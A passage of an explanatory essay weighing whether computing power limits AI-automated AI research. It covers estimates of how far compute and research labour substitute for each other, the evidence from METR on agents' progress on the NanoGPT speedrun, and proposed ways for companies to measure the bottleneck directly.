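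They estimated *σ* from spending at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies bought far more computing power per employee. This gives an estimate of 2.58, which suggests that computing power can easily replace labour.

But the models also became much larger, so an experiment close to the size of a leading model became more expensive relative to a researcher's salary. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power, their estimate was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

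The data are too limited to show which of these results is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training its main models. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI's split in 2024 was nearly the opposite, with about 90 per cent going to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. The ratio matters less than whether it stayed constant. If it changed a lot, the estimate based on near-frontier experiments could be badly wrong.

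METR's assessment provides some indirect evidence about how strictly computing power limits research. If *σ* were 0.5, extra labour alone could at most double research effort, so it couldn't triple the pace of algorithmic progress, as Cotra describes. If she is right about the pace and AI labour caused it, computing power can't be such a strict bottleneck. But Anthropic may also have run many more experiments than before, and we can't tell how many from the public evidence.

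Researchers can loosen the bottleneck by learning more from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts what will happen at full size, a company can run a thousand tests for the price of one full-size test. This is a one-time gain unless AI keeps getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. Experienced researchers have a sense of which small-scale results will hold up at full size, but they have written little of this knowledge down. Models could learn it from the leading companies' records of past experiments, which outsiders don't have.

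Agents also need computing power to think, and the benefit of more thinking can run out. In July 2026 METR reported that human work on the NanoGPT speedrun cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speed-up. Agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but their progress roughly stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars. Claude Fable 5 later kept making progress on a related task for almost nine days, so stronger models can delay this point, though nobody knows how far.

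Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest past gains depended on ever larger training runs, which is another reason to doubt a software-only explosion. But Cunningham and colleagues note that companies may have found algorithms suited to huge training runs because they expected to have ever more chips. An AI with a fixed number of chips would have good reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, and few people have tried hard to find out how good such algorithms could be.

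An AI company could measure the bottleneck directly by giving some randomly chosen research teams twice as many agents, others twice as much computing power for experiments, and others both. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest the cheaper option of asking research managers how much more progress they would expect in each case. If more agents produced little without more experiments, Forethought's forecast would be much less plausible, even if the agents needed very little human data.
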